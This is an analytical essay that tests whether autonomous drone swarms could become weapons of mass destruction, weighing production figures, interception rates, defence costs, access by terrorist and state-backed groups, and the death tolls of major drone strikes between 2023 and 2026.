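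Cruise missiles and Russia's Shahed-type drones already fly without pilots, to coordinates chosen beforehand. They can kill many people in a building, but they cannot follow people who leave it. Autonomous targeting would let an attacker pursue moving people without a pilot and without knowing where they will be. But it would replace only the pilots. People would still have to store, transport and launch the drones, and this work grows with the number of drones. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb took 18 months to prepare and used 117 drones.

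### Coordination and computing

Kallenborn considered the exchange of information the main limit on the size of a swarm. If every drone had to communicate with every other, a swarm of *n* drones would have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 communicating pairs. Ten drones would make 45 pairs, and 10,000 drones would make almost 50 million. Designers can avoid this growth by letting each drone communicate with only a few others, but each drone then has less information about what the rest are doing.

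Kallenborn expected growing computing power to raise the limit. A year after his study, he was more confident, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that creating a swarm was fundamentally a programming problem. He noted that engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had created the swarm of 103 microdrones that the Pentagon tested, and that others can copy the algorithms once someone has written them. He added that India had shown 75 drones at a parade and wanted to reach more than 1,000, and that the US Naval Postgraduate School was exploring the potential of a swarm of a million.

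These were mostly ambitions, and actual use has developed more slowly. More than four years after Kallenborn's article, Swarmer's groups in combat had at most eight drones. Kallenborn did warn that a robust military swarm would need serious design and testing, and flying a swarm in combat has turned out to be much harder than flying one in a parade.

Drones that find their own targets can attack without coordinating, so the more important limit is what each drone's software and computer can do. When Turchin wrote, the best self-driving systems were too heavy and used too much power for a small drone, and he reported an expectation that fitting one on a chip would take at least five to ten years. Eight years later, companies sell modules that keep a drone on a target after a pilot has marked it, but in Ukrainian forces people still choose most targets.

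Choussat argues that most of the difficulties of fighting with software-controlled drones disappear for an attacker who does not care which people die. On a battlefield, the software has to tell a camouflaged friend from an enemy, recognise decoys, anticipate defences and find the weak point of an armoured vehicle. The task is even harder if drones with different jobs have to work together. Choussat thinks that only humans can do these things for now.

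If he is right, premise 1 is closer to being true for terrorists, or for a government bent on massacre, than for an army. He infers this from abilities that engineers have demonstrated separately. He accepts that nobody has yet fully combined them in one small, cheap weapon, but treats that as a minor obstacle. The reported test near Bakhmut would support him if it happened as the developer described, but it would show only that ten drones could attack without pilots, not that thousands could.

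### Ten million drones a year

Weaver (2017) estimated in *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems* that with $10 million he could make drones like those in the film for roughly $200 each, if he made enough of them.

No country was making armed drones on anything like that scale when he wrote. Ukraine now makes far more. In 2025 its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small piloted drones. In July 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reported President Zelensky as saying that the country was making ten million drones a year and aimed for 20 million. A month earlier he had given ten million as the total expected by the end of 2026, according to the Ukrainian news report *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів* (Kostenko, 2026).

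In June, a senior defence ministry official gave a lower figure of four million drones a year, which could rise to 20 million with the allies' help (Korshak, 2026, *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies*). The official may have been counting only the drones the ministry buys, and the president all those the country makes. The difference matters little here, because Weaver's $10 million would have bought at most 50,000 drones at his price, and Ukraine would make that many in about two days at the president's rate or five at the official's.

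Drones are certainly cheap and numerous, but few of these millions are the kind of weapon the argument depends on. Most are short-range aircraft that a person flies. Choussat estimates that one costs about $500, and that a module that can finish an attack after the pilot loses contact costs about another $500. A drone with this module would cost around five times Weaver's estimate and still could not search for people by itself. Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, thought that mass production could bring the price down to $100, which is below Weaver's estimate. He assumed that half the drones would succeed and doubled the cost to allow for delivery, which gave $400 per death. He estimated that this would match the cost-effectiveness of a nuclear strike on a city, with a much cheaper development programme. The success rate was only an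 assumption, and it is the part of his calculation that premise 3 bears on.

Larger drones are much scarcer. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) reported an average output of 300 long-range drones a day in August. At that rate, annual output would be about 110,000, or roughly one percent of the ten million. Kallenborn noted in his study that drones become more expensive as their range, payload and software improve, and that this could cancel some of the advantage of using them in swarms.

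He did not apply the point to his own example of 10,000 drones "each equipped with large bombs and missiles". The best-known drone that can carry such weapons, the American MQ-9 Reaper, costs about $30 million, so 10,000 of them would cost about $300 billion. Such a fleet would pass any threshold for mass casualties, but no terrorist group could afford it. Cheap drones carry little, and Turchin assumes that a small one that destroys itself can kill at most one person. People who make the argument often assume that a swarm can have the lethality of large drones at the price of small ones.

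The production figures also come from a country at war, with a large industry and its government as the main customer. A commenter on Aguirre's post objected that hundreds of thousands of purpose-built killing machines would be an industrially significant order, beyond any non-state group. The commenter also said that three years after *Slaughterbots* nobody seemed to be developing the drones it showed, and took this as a sign that they were not that easy to make or that useful. Later events have contradicted that second remark as a judgement on small armed drones in general, but the objection about industry still stands. Premise 2 holds for states, but it helps a small group only if the group can buy or steal what a state has made, which premise 4 covers.

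### Rifles and shells can be multiplied too

The scaling argument may be too broad, because enough rifles, shells or bombs would also pass any threshold for mass casualties, and nobody calls a rifle a weapon of mass destruction. Kallenborn's example of 10,000 drones is open to the same objection, since 10,000 piloted aircraft with the same bombs and missiles would do as much damage. He wrote in his Modern War Institute article that "a number of factors" limit conventional weapons while few limit swarms, but he did not name them.

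Choussat met this objection when he posted his essay on an online forum as *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*. One reader pointed out that conventional weapons could also kill whole countries if a government used them indiscriminately, and asked what was new. Another thought that anyone who wanted to kill civilians at random could already use gas, germs or an ordinary siege. Choussat replied that drone parts are hard to sanction, that their civilian uses give buyers an excuse, and that an attacker can control the effects of drones more precisely than those of gas or germs. These are reasons to worry about who will obtain drones, but they do not explain why drones scale in a way that shells do not.

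Aguirre gives a better answer, defining a weapon of mass destruction by how many deaths one person can cause with it, "with very little additional support structure (like an army to command)". He argues that with guns, aircraft and tanks, deaths rise roughly in line with the number of people who take part. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, on a campaign website run by the Future of Life Institute, likewise argues that an army with twice as many guns needs twice as many soldiers to fire them, whereas one person can activate a swarm of any size.

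Past attacks provide a rough test. The table shows the number of deaths per attacker in several of them, counting only the people who carried out the attack and not commanders, ground crews or factory workers.

| Attack | Deaths | People who carried it out | Deaths per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery in the First World War | About 5 million | Several million gunners | One or two |
| Rwandan genocide, 1994 | 500,000 to 800,000 | About 200,000 | Three or four |
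| Bombing of Dresden, 1945 | About 25,000 | About 10,000 airmen | Two or three |
| Firebombing of Tokyo, March 1945 | 80,000 to 100,000 | About 3,300 airmen | 25 to 30 |
| Hijackings of 11 September 2001 | Almost 3,000 | 19 hijackers | More than 150 |
| Atomic bombing of Hiroshima | 90,000 to 146,000 | 12 men in one aircraft | 7,500 to 12,000 |

Aguirre's measure separates Hiroshima from Tokyo, which a definition based on the death toll cannot do. The two attacks killed similar numbers of people, but each airman over Hiroshima killed several hundred times as many as each airman over Tokyo. Artillery also fits his account, since killing millions of people with it in the First World War took millions of gunners.

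The other rows fit less well. Aguirre puts aircraft in the same class as guns, yet an airman over Tokyo killed at least ten times as many people as a typical gunner did in all of the First World War. The September 11 hijackers killed more people each, on average, than the crews over Tokyo did. If a high number of deaths per attacker were enough to make something a weapon of mass destruction, a lorry full of explosives would qualify too.

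The reply is stronger if it is about whether a higher death toll requires more people to carry out the attack. To repeat the Tokyo raid on another city, the US Army Air Forces needed another 300 crews, and to hijack twice as many airliners, al-Qaeda would have needed about twice as many hijackers. But an air force can use a more powerful nuclear bomb without adding anyone to the crew. The Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba, tested in 1961, was more than 3,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and one aircraft dropped it. If premise 1 were true, autonomous drones would also let an attacker raise the toll without adding people, because each additional drone would not need a pilot. The scaling argument does not apply to rifles, shells and piloted bombers because they lack this property.

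The number of deaths per person involved still depends on who is counted. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its height, and Kallenborn's figures for Hiroshima and Nagasaki add up to between 129,000 and 226,000 deaths. Counting everyone who helped to make the bombs therefore lowers the ratio to between one and two. Aguirre must therefore mean the people needed at the moment of attack. That is reasonable, since finished weapons can outlast the people who made them and be acquired by others. But drones also need crews to move and launch them, so one person could switch on a swarm of 10,000 only after many others had prepared it. None of the writers who make the scaling argument estimates how large those crews would be.

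The number of people needed also matters because people can refuse, desert or warn the victims. In Rwanda, the killers used mostly machetes, clubs and small arms, and the organisers could reach such a toll only because they persuaded or forced some 200,000 people to take part. Aguirre touches on this when he says that a weapon that cannot disobey its user removes an existing barrier to atrocities. The strongest version of the scaling argument is therefore that someone who wants to kill thousands of people needs far fewer others to agree if the weapons are autonomous.

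### How high the toll could go

Taken literally, "any number of deaths" includes everyone alive. Turchin, a researcher who studies risks of human extinction, concluded that drones alone could cause extinction, but that this was unlikely. He began with a deliberately simple model that ignored defences and motives. He assumed that each drone would kill one person and rounded the world population up to ten billion, so an attacker would need at least ten billion drones. At about $30 each, the price of the cheapest camera drones in 2018, they would cost $300 billion, excluding delivery. Turchin considered this beyond the means of even a superpower, and noted that biological weapons might cost thousands of times less.

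He then asked what would have to change for drones to threaten humanity. Their price would have to fall below $10, or perhaps below $1. Defences would have to lag, and the great powers would have to build swarms as strategic weapons against civilians, probably during an arms race or a world war. General AI would also have to arrive late, because he expected a superintelligent system to be a greater danger if it came first. He put the chance that all this would lead to extinction at about one percent, but did not derive that number from estimates for the separate conditions.

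Turchin thought that advances in manufacturing could make it possible to build tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s. At ten million a year, Ukraine would need a thousand years to make ten billion. Other countries make drones too, and output has grown quickly, but production is still several orders of magnitude short of what his model requires.

Turchin thought it much more likely that swarms would contribute to a catastrophe with several causes. In a world war, nuclear weapons might destroy cities and bunkers, and biological weapons might reach remote populations, while drones hunted people who were dispersed or lightly protected. The survivors might then be too few to keep an industrial civilisation going.

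Aguirre also relies on an indirect argument for his highest figures. He argues that autonomous weapons would make war between major powers, and therefore nuclear war, more likely. He estimates that a large nuclear war would kill one to seven billion people in the first year, and cites estimates of 0.5 to 20 percent for the chance of a nuclear war between global powers in the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth, the expected number of additional deaths would be between about 500,000 and 150 million. The commenter who doubted that a small group could build a swarm thought the lower estimates were more realistic and an increase of a tenth was too pessimistic. The same commenter also considered possible benefits. About 87,000 people were dying each year in conflicts involving states, and if automation cut that by a quarter, it would save some 650,000 lives over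 three decades. No data support either the tenth or the quarter. Aguirre's calculation also counts deaths caused by nuclear weapons, so it cannot support the claim that swarms themselves could reach any death toll. A book chapter by Maas, Matteucci and Cooke on military AI and global catastrophe treats swarms and AI in and around nuclear forces as separate scenarios.

Kallenborn's own estimates of the harm are lower than his argument implies. In his *Bulletin* article, he wrote that swarms were unlikely to do as much harm as the Tsar Bomba or most other major nuclear weapons. He compared the worst case to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, with tens of thousands of deaths, and expected most swarms to do far less harm. In *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, a talk for START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, he likened swarms to chemical weapons, to biological weapons that do not spread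 from person to person, and potentially to low-yield nuclear weapons.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that swarms can pass any threshold. If a swarm can always grow, it can eventually kill more people than a hydrogen bomb, and Kallenborn does not say what would stop it. He reaches Nagasaki's toll by supposing 39,000 armed drones, one for each death in his lowest estimate. Each drone would have to find and kill a different person, and none could fail or be shot down. He notes that fewer drones would be needed if each one's explosives could harm several people, but not that more would be needed if some missed. His figure assumes a perfect attack, and premise 3 is about how far a real attack would fall short of a perfect one.

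To matter for AI policy, a swarm would not have to kill as many people as the Nagasaki bomb. OpenAI's framework sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and the laws in California and New York set theirs at more than 50. An attacker with a modest number of drones and a few dozen pilots might pass the lower threshold without any autonomy.

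## Whether defences and limited access would keep the toll down

A month after the film *Slaughterbots* came out, Paul Scharre published a critique in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, disputed the last two premises of the scaling argument, that enough drones would reach people and that someone willing to use them for mass killing could obtain them. He thought the film was effective propaganda but failed as an argument for banning autonomous weapons.

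Scharre accepted that engineers could build the drone in the film, but objected to how governments and terrorists behave in it. Marks (2018), an engineer who quotes the critique at length in *Slaughterbots*, an article for the website Mind Matters, lists four things that Scharre says the film assumes:

- governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction
- no effective defence against them exists
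- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists
- terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks

Scharre thought these assumptions ranged from "questionable, at best" to "completely fanciful". Russell and his co-authors answered him point by point the next month. Scharre closed the exchange in February with *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), which he meant to explain the disagreement rather than continue it. He wrote that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, because that depends as much on politics and how institutions react as on engineering. Governments and armed groups have had almost nine years to react since then.

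### Mass production for war

Russell's group replied to the first point that states may have good reasons to build large drone armies. They have been right about the numbers. Russia adds 1.5 million drones a year to Ukraine's ten million, according to a figure President Putin gave in April 2025, cited in *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, report that Russia's drone assembly complex at Alabuga, Tatarstan, grew by 340 hectares over the year. Moscow plans to make up to 3,000 jet-powered drones a month, according to UNN's *Україна перехоплює до 99% російських ударних дронів*, a Ukrainian news report from November 2026. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, expects the production of cheap, precise weapons to accelerate.

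Scharre doubted the purpose of such swarms as well as their numbers, and he has been closer to the truth about purpose. Armies buy these drones to hit soldiers, vehicles, airfields and power stations. In the comments on his forum post, *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, Choussat conceded that countries able to mass-produce drones for indiscriminate killing have not done so, because in most wars an army needs to tell its targets apart. He expects this restraint to weaken, because a drone with simple sensors will always cost less than one that can tell targets apart.

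One of Choussat's readers suggested that a weak state without nuclear weapons might build a drone fleet to deter attacks by threatening an enemy's cities. The reader thought this more likely than terrorism, since a state could easily organise the industrial effort and an insurgent group would struggle to hide it. Kallenborn's view that swarms are poor deterrents counts against this, but governments do sometimes buy weapons that deter badly. Choussat replied that if many states owned such fleets, small regional wars could become extremely lethal.

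A government's reason for buying drones also does little to protect civilians, because the government can change targets much faster than it can build factories. Russia sends growing numbers of its long-range military drones at Ukrainian cities.

### How many drones get through

Scharre called the film's portrayal of helplessness a "farce". He wrote that the US government was already working on many ways to stop small drones, and that chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film. Russell's group answered that defence is difficult. Neither side had much evidence from large attacks at the time. There is now a great deal, but nearly all of it is about long-range drones.

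Ukraine has published interception figures for the longest time. Its forces stopped 80.2 percent of Russia's drones in December 2025 and 90 percent in March 2026, while the attacks were growing (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). Ukraine had begun to use interceptor drones, small aircraft that hunt other drones, on a large scale. Harasym and colleagues counted more than 3,500 Russian aircraft destroyed by these interceptors by May.

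Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones. It launched about 350 of them in June, 1,500 in July and 2,730 in September, when Ukraine stopped only about 55 percent. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to foresee the change. Ukraine's defences have largely recovered since. In the week of 22–28 November, they shot down 77 percent of the jet drones and stopped 91 percent of the others (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). On 6 December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80 percent or more for jet drones and 95 to 100 percent, depending on the weather, for the older, propeller-driven kind (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). The 91 percent figure from a week earlier is lower, but it also covers decoys and other types.

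The Gulf states did about as well against Iran. The United Arab Emirates had detected 812 drones by 3 March and intercepted 755 of them, or 93 percent, according to a Reuters factbox (2026). Five days later the totals were 1,422 and 1,342, or 94 percent. After that the Emirates published less, according to Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026). By June the Gulf states together claimed more than 7,000 interceptions, according to Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026), but that total combines drones with ballistic missiles and omits the number of launches, so it can't be used to calculate an interception rate.

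All these figures come from the defending side, which has reasons to overstate them. Even if they are accurate, they do not put a ceiling on the death toll. If a defence stops a fixed share of drones, an attacker can get more through by launching more, so the defence only raises the cost of each death. Kallenborn's estimate that 39,000 drones could cause a death toll like Nagasaki's assumed a perfect attack. Against a defence that stops 90 percent, the attacker would need 390,000. If the defence stopped only 80 percent, 195,000 would be enough, because twice the share of drones would get through.

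The share of drones that a real defence stops can vary. It can fall if interceptors run out, and Drapatyi said that Ukraine has trouble getting missiles for its F-16 fighters, which account for 40 percent of the jet drones it shoots down. The share can also rise during a record offensive, as it did in Ukraine in the spring. Rose judged in *Air and Missile Defense in the Gulf* that defences could blunt Iran's strategy only if they kept pace with the scale and speed of future attacks, which fairly describes what has happened in Ukraine too.

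The drones that get through still do serious harm. In the November week, about 255 jet drones and 70 others got past Ukraine's defences. More Ukrainian civilians have been killed in 2026 than in any year since 2022, though ballistic missiles are part of the reason. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) cites an Associated Press count of more than 115 drone or missile strikes in the Gulf by the end of August, claimed by Iran or militias it backs, which damaged 26 military bases and other sites with American equipment.

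### Protecting a base and protecting a city

Ukraine and the Emirates were at war and expected the drones, which were large and had to cross long stretches of defended territory. The film is about an attack by small drones in a country at peace, so national interception rates give almost no information about it. The best evidence is therefore how well governments have prepared for such an attack.

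Preparation is expensive even for a military site, which has a fence and a commander with authority to act. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated in *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that a layered defence for a typical installation would cost about $74 million, plus at least $5 million a year to support. Equipping 100 bases would cost $7.4 billion, and the equipment may need replacing every four to five years, according to Small Wars Journal's *CBO: Counter-Drone Defense Could Cost $7.4 Billion* (2026). Equipping all 824 US military installations at the same price would cost about $61 billion, though many are smaller than the typical one.

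The United States is spending heavily on counter-drone work by past standards. Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* cites an estimate of about $7.5 billion for all such American work in 2026. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force has asked for $580.3 million for research and development in 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon's Counter-Drone Task Force Seeks More Than $580 Million For R&D*. But domestic defences still have gaps. *One year in, America's counter-drone task force* (Vincent and Wilkinson, 2026) reports hundreds of unexplained drone incursions over several years, some above sensitive military sites, and quotes the head of the task force as saying he still had "a ton of work to do".

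Cities have had far less protection. Since 2018, stadiums and other venues have asked the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security for counter-drone help 121,000 times and received it 77 times, according to CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?*, a study of the 2026 football World Cup. State and local officers in the United States could not legally bring down a drone until December 2025, when Congress changed the law. About 60 officers then completed an FBI course in time for the tournament's matches in 11 US cities.

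Federal grants for communities total $500 million over two years. The first $250 million went to the 11 host states and the Washington area, according to Newsroom America's *Mullin Joins White House Task Force at Drone Security Forum* (2026). At the Budget Office's price, that would equip three or four typical bases.

Money is only part of the difficulty. Debris from a drone shot down over a full stadium may fall on the crowd, which is less of a worry for soldiers on a battlefield. American skies are also full of legitimate aircraft. By early July the FBI had seized more than 500 drones during the World Cup, and very few of their owners meant any harm. The tournament showed how police handle careless hobbyists, but not whether the defences Scharre and Russell were arguing about would work, because nobody attacked it with a large number of drones.

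Like the costlier equipment, chicken wire has to be put up beforehand. It may protect a building whose owner expects an attack, but it doesn't protect people in a street. Scharre was more cautious about defences on another occasion, when he said that swarms would be "devilishly hard to target", as quoted in *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* (Ware, 2019). The assumption that no effective defence exists is plainly false for a country at war that has had years to prepare, but it is close to true for most public places in peacetime.

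### Drones in the hands of armed groups

Scharre's argument about access depends on the difference between crude weapons and military ones. He conceded that nothing could keep terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, and compared this to terrorists using cars to ram crowds. He argued only that governments would keep control of military-grade drones. Russell's group thought terrorists could obtain many drones.

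Independent groups have so far mostly used crude drones. The Islamic State group made its first successful drone attack in combat in 2016, when it killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, and it announced a special drone unit the following year. In August 2018 someone tried to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with exploding drones. In October 2026 Small Wars Journal published an analysis of armed drones operated by the Colombian guerrilla groups ELN and FARC. The general who commands US forces in North America said Mexican cartels fly drones across the American border "all the time". American officials say criminals use drones to deliver drugs as well as to carry out attacks, so border crossings are a poor measure of armed drone use.

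Groups with a government behind them have done much better. Iran has supplied Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen with drones that neither group could easily have developed alone. For these groups, Iran's willingness to supply weapons matters more than the question Scharre's assumption addressed, which was whether governments can keep military weapons from terrorists.

Choussat argues, citing the Houthis as a precedent, that a state pays to develop a weapon, mass production lowers its price, and the state's proxies and eventually smugglers get hold of it. A reader of *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology* objected that parts can spread this way but the software that lets a drone find people can't, because it needs long testing. The objection is reasonable for a group that has to write its own software, but weaker for one whose sponsor has already written it, because software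 costs almost nothing to copy.

Ware expected terrorists to get autonomous weapons through their own engineers, open sale or leaks. He called the likelihood of an attack low, but in the next sentence called the threat "imminent". Seven years later, there is no public evidence that a terrorist group has killed anyone with a drone that chose its own target.

### Large plots

Scharre wrote his last piece after two recent attacks by armed groups, one with 13 drones against Russian forces in Syria and the other with three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi oil tanker in the Red Sea. He predicted more such attacks, with larger numbers of drones that would be more autonomous and eventually coordinate with each other. He still thought non-state groups were unlikely to use enough drones to reasonably count as weapons of mass destruction.

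An autonomous swarm attack would need no pilots, but people would still have to buy, store and transport the drones, and the authorities could notice any of these steps. One reader of Choussat's post argued that intelligence services have a good record against domestic groups whose members must work together, and that they are more likely to catch a plot if it is more complex.

The reader gave no figures, and a detection rate would be hard to calculate because abandoned plots usually stay secret, while prosecutors announce the plots they stop and successful attacks become public. Individual cases do fit the argument. The FBI had informants around Philippi months before he set out for the Nashville substation. According to CSIS, federal prosecutors unsealed a complaint in June 2026 accusing five men of plotting to fly drones with explosives over a martial arts event at the White House. Both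 plots, as alleged, were far smaller than anything in *Slaughterbots*, and a group that wanted thousands of drones would have many more purchases to hide.

State-backed groups have more room to organise because they often control territory, but they can still be detected. Readers of Choussat's post disagreed about Hezbollah. One considered it exactly the sort of group that would want such a weapon and use it, while another doubted that it could hide the programme from Israeli intelligence.

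### Trucks, rifles and money

Several of those readers thought Choussat had overlooked how easy it already is to kill people. One argued that a terrorist without a state's resources or a particular target would do better with a rifle or a truck, because either takes far less skill for the harm it does. In Nice in July 2016, one man with a truck killed 86 people. Another reader found this comforting because rifles and trucks have been available for decades, so we know roughly how often terrorists use them and how many people they kill. If drones are no deadlier than trucks, they should not make terrorism much worse.

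The best reply came from a reader who agreed that a truck's great advantage is simplicity, because one person can prepare the attack without alerting anyone. But a second truck needs a second driver, and more money does not help a group that has run out of people willing to die or go to prison. Autonomous drones would carry the same risk of discovery as other explosives, but their number could grow with the budget. On this view, the danger depends on whether terrorists are short of money or short of recruits. Ware had made the related point that attackers who can stay far away need not be suicidal, so more people might be willing to take part.

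The reply is sound in principle, but it applies to few of the terrorists who now use trucks. The same reader guessed that a typical attacker in a Western country could save a few tens of thousands of dollars a year. Choussat estimates that a small drone and its module cost about $1,000, so a year's savings would buy a few dozen drones, and each would still need a pilot to choose its target. To replace people with money on the scale the argument requires, a group would need both a large budget and weapons that nobody yet sells.

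Wealth does not always enable a group to kill many people. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, was rich, had trained scientists among its members and built its own chemical plant. Its attack killed 14 people, about a sixth as many as the lorry attack in Nice. A commenter on Choussat's post doubted that any violent non-state group today matches Aum's technical sophistication.

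Drones might still appeal to terrorists for reasons other than the death toll. The reader who defended the scaling argument believed that a machine hunting people through a crowd would frighten the public more than another bombing. Someone else replied that most terrorists want to change a policy, and that fear alone does not achieve that. Neither point is evidence that drones would kill more people.

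### Three kinds of attacker

Scharre and Russell often seem to have had different attackers in mind, and the four assumptions do not hold equally for all of them.

| What the film assumes | State at war | State-backed group | Small independent cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government mass-produces the drones | Yes, though as military weapons | Yes, the sponsor does | Yes, but for its own forces |
| No effective defence exists | No, a prepared country stops most long-range drones | No, if the target country is prepared | Largely true of ordinary public places |
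| The attacker can get military-grade drones | Yes | Yes, if the sponsor agrees | Not so far |
| The attacker can mount a large coordinated attack | Yes | Some can | Unlikely |

A state at war has the factories, crews and time it needs, so only defences and the fear of retaliation limit the toll. It also has the least need of autonomous drones for killing civilians, because it already has other ways to do so. In the November week when Russia launched more than 1,900 drones at Ukraine, it also dropped more than 1,600 bombs from aircraft, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА* (2026).

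Drone swarms would change more for a state-backed group, which has few aircraft and no large arms industry. Its sponsor can supply finished weapons, and drones let the group reach people across a border that its fighters cannot cross. Its main restraint is political, because the group and its sponsor both have something to lose if the victim's government strikes back, and the sponsor can withhold its best weapons. One of Choussat's readers thought that groups holding territory would have to weigh the gains of such a programme against the risk of retaliation, while Choussat worried more about mobile cells that could absorb it.

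A small independent cell would face the weakest defences of the three, because it could attack an ordinary street or stadium, but it has the least to attack with. For now, the limits on what it can buy, build and keep secret protect the public better than any counter-drone system. Those limits would loosen if a state's finished weapons, with their software, reached the black market. Choussat cites no case of drones that choose their own targets being sold there.

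## What drone attacks have killed so far

Drone attacks have killed thousands of civilians in the past three years, but only a few single attacks may have killed more than a hundred people each. The laws in California and New York count the deaths from one incident, not the toll for a war, which adds up thousands of separate strikes. Russell's claim was also about one attack with a great many drones, rather than years of attacks with a few drones each.

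### One incident or several

Journalists, monitors and lawyers differ on where one attack ends and the next begins. A practical rule is to count strikes as one incident if the same attacker makes them on the same town or site and the last arrives while people are still dealing with the first.

This rule counts follow-up strikes as part of the same attack as the first. On the evening of 3 December 2023, the Nigerian army hit a religious gathering in the village of Tudun Biri twice. The second strike came about 30 minutes after the first and killed people who had rushed to help, according to Amnesty International's *Military attempting to cover up mass killing of civilians* (2023). At Kalogi, in Sudan's South Kordofan state, a drone fired three missiles on 4 December 2025. A local official quoted by Sudan Tribune (2025) said the first hit a kindergarten, the second came as residents gathered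 to rescue the wounded, and the third hit the hospital receiving them. It makes little sense to count these as three attacks, because the first strike brought together the victims of the other two.

The choice of how to count matters more when drones attack several cities in one night. Suppose that 600 drones attack six cities and kill ten people in each. This is six incidents if each city is counted separately, but a single incident with 60 deaths, above the 50-death threshold in the state laws, if the operation is counted as a whole. A court deciding who is responsible has a reason to count the whole operation, because one order launched it. Counting by city is better for judging how deadly a weapon is, because otherwise any weapon would look catastrophic if it were used against enough cities.

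Attacks that go on for days raise the same problem. In August 2026, a drone killed 37 people in the village of Myla, near Kyiv, on what The News International's *Russian drone attack kills 37 Ukrainians* (2026) described as the third straight day of attacks on the capital and its surroundings. The combined deaths from all three days would be the toll of a short campaign. In Sudan, a strike killed 80 people at a transport hub in the town of Al Dibab on the evening of 18 October 2026, according to AFP's *Sudan army strike in disputed territory kills 53* (2026). The next morning, drones hit Amiet market in Abyei, an area that Sudan and South Sudan both claim. These count as two incidents because they hit different towns.

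### The deadliest single attacks

The table lists six of the deadliest drone attacks since October 2023 for which at least two organisations or officials have given a death toll. Each range gives the lowest and highest counts.

| Attack | Deaths | Injuries | Drones used | Who chose the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military academy, Homs, Syria, 5 October 2023 | 63 to 112 | 277 | Armed drones, by most accounts | Unknown, as nobody claimed the attack |
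| Religious gathering, Tudun Biri, Nigeria, 3 December 2023 | 85 to more than 120 | No firm count | Army drone | Army personnel, by mistake |
| Mosque, El Fasher, Sudan, 19 September 2025 | About 70 to 78 | No firm count | Drone, type not established | No sign that the drone did |
| Kindergarten and hospital, Kalogi, Sudan, 4 December 2025 | 79 to 114 | No firm count | One drone with missiles, by a local account | No sign that the drone did |
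| Amiet market, Abyei, 19 October 2026 | 30 to 226 | 27 to about 59 | Sudanese army drones, type not established | The army, by an officer's account |
| Market, Nyala, Sudan, 26 October 2026 | 21 to more than 100 | More than 40 to more than 150 | Army drone, though one group reported shelling | The army, by an allied force's account |

The strike on Al Dibab is left out because its toll rests on a single report. The same is true of a claim that Ethiopian government drones killed 98 Tigrayan troops in November 2026. An unnamed commander made the claim, and Ncube (2026) could not confirm it in *Commander Claims Drones Killed 98 in Tigray*. The conflict monitor ACLED had no record of such a strike.

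The death toll from the drone strike on Amiet market in Abyei is uncertain. Local authorities first announced 53 deaths and at least 27 injuries (Hürriyet Daily News, *Sudan army strike in disputed territory kills 53*, 2026). Later that day, Abyei's information minister told the Associated Press that 153 people had died (*Drone strike on a market in disputed African region of Abyei*). The next day he raised the count to 226, counting 153 bodies in one mass grave and 73 in another (Ynet, *At least 226 reported killed in Sudan drone strike on crowded market*, 2026).

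The United Nations gave a much lower figure. More than two weeks after the attack, its head of peacekeeping told the Security Council that at least 30 people had died and about 59 had been hurt. Peacekeepers were still checking whether that was too low, according to allAfrica's *Deadly Drone Strikes Mark 'New and Concerning' Threat, UN Peacekeeping Chief Warns* (2026). It probably was, since one witness told Reuters they saw 28 burned bodies in a single spot, and the fire burned some victims beyond recognition, which makes them hard to count. But every high figure comes from one official in a local administration that blames Sudan's army for the attack.

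The counts for Homs differ because each organisation required a different standard of proof. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry* (2024) verified 63 individual deaths, 37 of them civilians, at a graduation ceremony attended by about 2,000 civilian guests. Syrian state media had announced 89 deaths and 277 injuries the day after the attack, according to AFP's *Syria buries dead after military academy drone attack* (2023). The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, counted 112 dead, according to Arab News' *Syria buries dead after military academy drone attack* (2023). The UN figure includes only verified deaths, so it is best read as a minimum.

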